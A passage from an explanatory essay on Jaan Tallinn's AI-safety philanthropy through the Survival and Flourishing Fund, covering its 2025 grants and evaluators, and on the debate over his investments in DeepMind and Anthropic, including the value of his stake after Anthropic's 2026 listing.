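| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $3.58 million |

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 86% of the money went to work on AI and 7% to biosecurity, the prevention of harm from dangerous organisms. These shares are rough because they are based on a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations.

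The AI Futures Project was due $2.035 million. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation, was due $1.635 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was due $1.607 million. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people buying the makings of a dangerous virus, was due $1.5 million. Four more organisations were due over $1 million each: Lightcone Infrastructure, Palisade Research, a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation, and the research group PIBBSS. These eight accounted for about a third of the total, and the Fairness Track recommended no money for any of them.

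The amount a grantee receives can differ greatly between tracks. MIRI got $1.561 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. Two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were Main Track Recommenders, and neither sat on the Freedom Track. The small Main Track figure does not necessarily mean that its members thought little of MIRI, since a Recommender's curve falls as others give. Of the total, $1.392 million was a one-to-one matching pledge, and MIRI had until the end of 2025 to raise the same amount elsewhere. The remaining $215,000 was a speculation grant.

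FAR AI, which does technical safety research, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, while MIRI received nothing from it. An applicant like FAR AI can do well without one especially strong supporter if enough Recommenders value it.

### A small group of evaluators

A reader of Tallinn's 2024 overview thanked him for funding what looked like a huge share, perhaps a majority, of the worthwhile attempts to avert catastrophe. The reader gave no figures, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a small group of evaluators has great influence over which ideas the field pursues and which researchers can afford to stay in it.

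Several people hold more than one role. Five of the nine Recommenders whom SFF named in 2025 also appear on its public list of Speculators: Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár. SFF had also named Mowshowitz, Watson and Solaiman as Recommenders in 2024. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants and approves some of them, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which was due $1.311 million in 2025. To prevent Speculators who are also Recommenders from evaluating their own speculation grants, SFF excludes their valuations when it judges those grants.

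Some of this overlap goes back to the field's beginnings. Tallinn has said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. He says so much of his money goes to the United States partly because of this history and the greater choice of projects there.

The special tracks guarantee seats to people with other priorities, but the tracks did not have equal influence in 2025. The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed 41% of the money. Watson and Mowshowitz had served on that track the year before. The Fairness Track fell short of its minimum estimate. Tallinn's choices probably explain much of the gap, since his curves determine how far he defers to each Recommender. SFF also says that Recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks meant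 less than usual.

Matching pledges give other donors more control, because those donors decide how much of a pledge a recipient can collect. But the pledges cannot help an applicant whom no Recommender wanted to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) invites other donors to contribute more directly, by listing what the same process would have funded with another $5 million or $15 million. With the larger sum, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have been due a further $1.21 million. The list could bring in new money, but donors who follow it would be relying on the judgment of the same twelve people.

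SFF's recommendations do not bind Tallinn, and he can make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. This limits the evaluators' power but leaves the final decision with one donor. Since 2024, SFF has also had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

### The 2026 rounds

For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million of Tallinn's money. It set aside $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. It also added three theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. SFF expected to announce the main results in September and the theme results by the end of November.

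Each theme round has its own Recommenders with relevant expertise, so these rounds should widen the pool of evaluators more than the tracks have. SFF says it wants to support work that past rounds may have overlooked, and applicants do not need a connection to AI. The self-enhancement round is still close to Tallinn's main concern. In announcing it, SFF quotes the CAIS statement and argues that people may need to improve their abilities, especially their intelligence, to keep pace with AI.

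### The policies he wants to fund

Tallinn gives the Recommenders written guidance on his priorities. His published list has included laws making AI developers liable for harm, labelling requirements, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI, committees that could veto training runs, and a global off-switch.

A critic of his investments told him that these measures would put little pressure on AI companies. The critic had liked the liability proposal but thought industry lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. In the critic's view, labels would inform the public without stopping anyone, and veto committees would give a false sense of security, because companies and governments had repeatedly ignored, overruled or restructured supposedly independent boards. The critic thought certification, speed limits and the off-switch were so complicated that companies could accept them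 and undermine them later. The critic suggested funding local coalitions to block the construction of large data centres.

Tallinn thanked the critic, said the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and passed the comments to the people drafting one.

The criticism is strongest on the veto committees, because a body without legal force depends on the goodwill of the company it is supposed to restrain. It is weaker on the off-switch, which would be a severe restriction if it worked but is hard to build in a way that rival governments would trust. Tallinn has funded work on this problem through the smaller SFF round of 2024, which supported research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips that could enforce agreed limits or prove that a user had kept to them.

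His grants also go beyond the list. Besides the AI Policy Institute, the 2025 recipients included Encode, which campaigns for AI laws (due $516,000); OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies (due $251,000); and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (due $150,000). These organisations can apply some of the outside pressure the critic wanted, though none is a local coalition against data centres.

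## Tallinn's investments in AI companies and the objection to them

Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic, one of the companies he wants governments to stop from training new models. He helped finance its start in 2021 and had backed DeepMind about a decade earlier. He describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Critics object that someone who expects AI to cause extinction should not help found AI companies.

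### DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. Google bought the company in 2014. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that shares would go to a worried investor instead of an indifferent one.

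Accounts differ on whether Tallinn funded OpenAI. Kahn calls him an early backer, while Semafor reports that he offered to pay for its safety research and met its staff regularly but never put money in. Semafor's account is later and more specific, so it is probably right.

One of the people Tallinn met at OpenAI was Dario Amodei, whom he knew through MIRI. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch at once. In 2021 Tallinn led the Series A for Amodei's company, Anthropic, which was its first large round of outside investment. Tallinn and other investors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, put in $124 million in total. Tallinn did not take a board seat, but he wanted someone he trusted to have one and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

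Tallinn was glad that the new company focused on safety, but he thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development. By the time he spoke to Semafor, shortly after the pause letter, he believed that his plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed the letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems.

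### What the stake is worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. The $107.3 billion total includes a private placement. By the end of the first week, the company was worth $1.6 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

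News reports in December put Tallinn's stake at about $18 billion. At the listing price, that would be about 217 million shares, or roughly 1.1% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares before the listing. Afterwards, their holdings were worth about $20 billion each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). A stake slightly smaller than a founder's is believable for the investor who led the first round, but the $18 billion figure is an estimate and changes with the share price.

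Nearly all of this value is recent. Fortune (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when 1.1% of it would have been worth about $700 million. Tallinn's share was probably somewhat larger then, because issuing new shares dilutes existing ones. Even so, his stake was worth much less when he defended the investment in 2025 than it is now.

Tallinn's stake in Anthropic gives him little formal power. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing in the United States, the co-founders jointly receive 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust chooses most of the board. With about 1% of the shares, Tallinn cannot outvote either, so taking the place of investors who are indifferent to safety does not let him direct the company. He can still try to persuade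 its leaders, but they don't have to follow his advice.

The AI companies Tallinn has invested in are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, which is what he most wants to prevent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Mowshowitz has evaluated grants for Tallinn and shares many of his worries, so he is not a neutral reader. He also thinks the company plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, which would make the filing a poor guide to how Anthropic would act under pressure.

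### The case against investing

The strongest form of the objection starts from Tallinn's own beliefs. He thinks advanced AI may kill everyone and that a new AI company may speed up the race to build it. Early investors also lend a company their reputations. Tallinn's name helped a company that promised safety more than an ordinary fund's would have, because engineers who feared AI could take his investment as a sign that the project was responsible. The investor then owns a stake that gains value as the company advances, which gives him a reason to think well of it. Grants funded by the profits may do some good, but they cannot make up for an extinction that the company helped to cause.

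Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic for similar reasons. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety, or to take part in work that he thought increased existential risk. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

Anthropic's own leaders take the danger of bias seriously. Fortune (2026) describes reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. Amodei has also reportedly expressed concern about the effects of the company's enormous financial incentives.

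Tallinn accepts part of the objection. In an online discussion in 2025, he said that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around the time he invested. He also agreed that it was uncertain whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the development and competition the money encouraged. But he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused to invest.

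A critic in the discussion suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a startup before investing in it. Engineers considering a job there could then decide for themselves, and the public could use the published concerns to hold the executives accountable. Tallinn replied that he very rarely had such concerns, and could not remember a case outside AI in which he had feared that a startup would do more harm than good. This answer is weak because the critic's proposal matters most for AI companies, and Tallinn did have concerns about Anthropic.

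### Would others have paid?

Tallinn's main defence is that Anthropic would have existed without him. He said that prominent AI founders had no trouble raising money, and that several other companies started by former OpenAI staff had taken venture capital from the beginning. He thought Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms.

Later investments partly support Tallinn. About a year after the Series A, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Google had invested $300 million by spring 2023, and Fortune reports that Amazon began investing that year and put in a total of about $8 billion. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports that fear of catastrophe has not driven investors away since. This shows that money was plentiful once Anthropic had a team and some results, but it is weaker evidence about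 2021, before ChatGPT made language models popular. The best support for Tallinn about that year is that his critic came to agree that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. That was an informed guess, and neither man could point to an offer that the founders had turned down.

But Tallinn also believes that the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy much. If so, he and Moskovitz gave them something an ordinary fund could not. Patient investors may have let Anthropic be more careful, which would count in favour of the investment. They may also have helped it recruit people who would have avoided a more commercial company, which would have made it a stronger competitor. Tallinn thinks the effect on early recruitment is plausible but unclear. His defence of the money he supplied is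 therefore stronger than his defence of the endorsement that came with it.

### If every worried investor reasoned the same way

Tallinn concedes that the objection is fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, in which a person chooses as if setting the choice of everyone who reasons the same way. He uses the term loosely, to mean that people should judge a policy by what happens when everyone like them follows it, instead of judging a single act.

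Suppose ten worried investors can each supply a tenth of a new company's first round, and each expects the money to arrive whether or not they contribute. All ten invest, and the company gets its money because each of them thought refusing was pointless. If they had decided as a group, they could have all refused. That might have stopped the company, but if ordinary funds were ready to replace their money, it would have started anyway, with less worried owners.

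Tallinn's circle was small enough for the example to be realistic. He said that his policy was correlated in practice with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. If he is right about venture capital, Anthropic would still have had enough money after a joint refusal, but it would have lacked the approval of the people best known for worrying about AI. His critic thought that the company could have lost much of its base of support if the wider AI safety community had refused, but admitted that the community would then have alienated the founders and given up the profits and any influence over their work.

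Dai did not want his refusal used as support for the theory. He suspected that human decisions depend on too many differences in temperament, ethics and beliefs for one person's choice to settle many others', and that the group that reasons alike might be tiny. If he is right, Tallinn conceded more than he needed to, at least about the effect of his choice on other investors. Dai's own reasons for refusing still hold, because a lone investor can signal approval, contribute to dangerous work and become biased.

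### Selling the shares in time

Tallinn's other two replies concern his grants. He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks safety work needs his grants more if AI progresses faster. Together these make his Anthropic stake a hedge, because the shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly. If governments halted training, the shares might lose value, but his grants would be needed less urgently.

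However, the growth in his giving up to 2024 is poor evidence for this. Tallinn told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and his five-year pledge followed the price of ether, so his giving could have grown even if the money didn't come from AI.

The hedge also fails if Tallinn cannot sell in time. He admitted in 2025 that his policy "does not work too well" if advanced AI is very close, because he cannot fund grants with private-company shares he has no way to sell. When asked whether he had taken any profit from Anthropic yet, he answered only that illiquidity was a big constraint.

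The listing removes much of that constraint in stages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) sets out the proposed rules for existing holders. Some staff could sell a limited number of shares from the first day of trading. Other restricted shares would become eligible for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, subject to caps and conditions. Those dates fall between mid-December 2026 and early February 2027.

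If these terms cover Tallinn's shares, selling 1% of an $18 billion stake would bring in about $180 million before tax, more than three times the grants he reported for 2024. He would have far less reason to cite illiquidity as a reason not to give more. The price could fall before he sells, and grantees would still need time to hire and finish their research. Tallinn talks of extinction within a few years, so the money may arrive only just in time to help.

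Existing holders also sold some shares in the offering. It is unclear whether Tallinn was among them, or whether he has formally pledged any of his stake to charity. Moskovitz has done more than state a policy. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, which makes it hard for outsiders to track the money.

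Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Tallinn's policy of spending the proceeds from his shares on AI safety is also a statement of intent, though he has a long record of making large grants. Moving the shares to a charity would bind him more firmly and reduce his personal interest in their price.

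### The stake and his call for a halt

Tallinn would presumably lose money if governments imposed the moratorium he wants. If it halved Anthropic's share price, an $18 billion stake would fall by $9 billion. The company could still sell its existing models, but Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which makes sense only if the business keeps growing fast. People usually have more reason to believe a warning when the speaker would be worse off if others acted on it.

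Tallinn's sacrifice is smaller than it looks. He loses money only if governments act, and investors have so far ignored talk of catastrophe, so the warning alone costs him little. Money would also be of no use to him if everyone died. Almost anyone who sincerely expected extinction unless AI development was halted would give up their shares to prevent it. His potential loss is therefore evidence that he is sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

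Tallinn's history is better evidence of his sincerity. He had worried about AI for twelve years before he invested in Anthropic, and he funds groups that want to restrain it. Moskovitz, who gave up any personal profit from his stake, also says Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, so owning the shares does not explain the view. Bias is more likely to affect Tallinn's comparisons between companies. He partly owned Anthropic when he called it "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. That judgement deserves more suspicion than his call for a halt, which would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.
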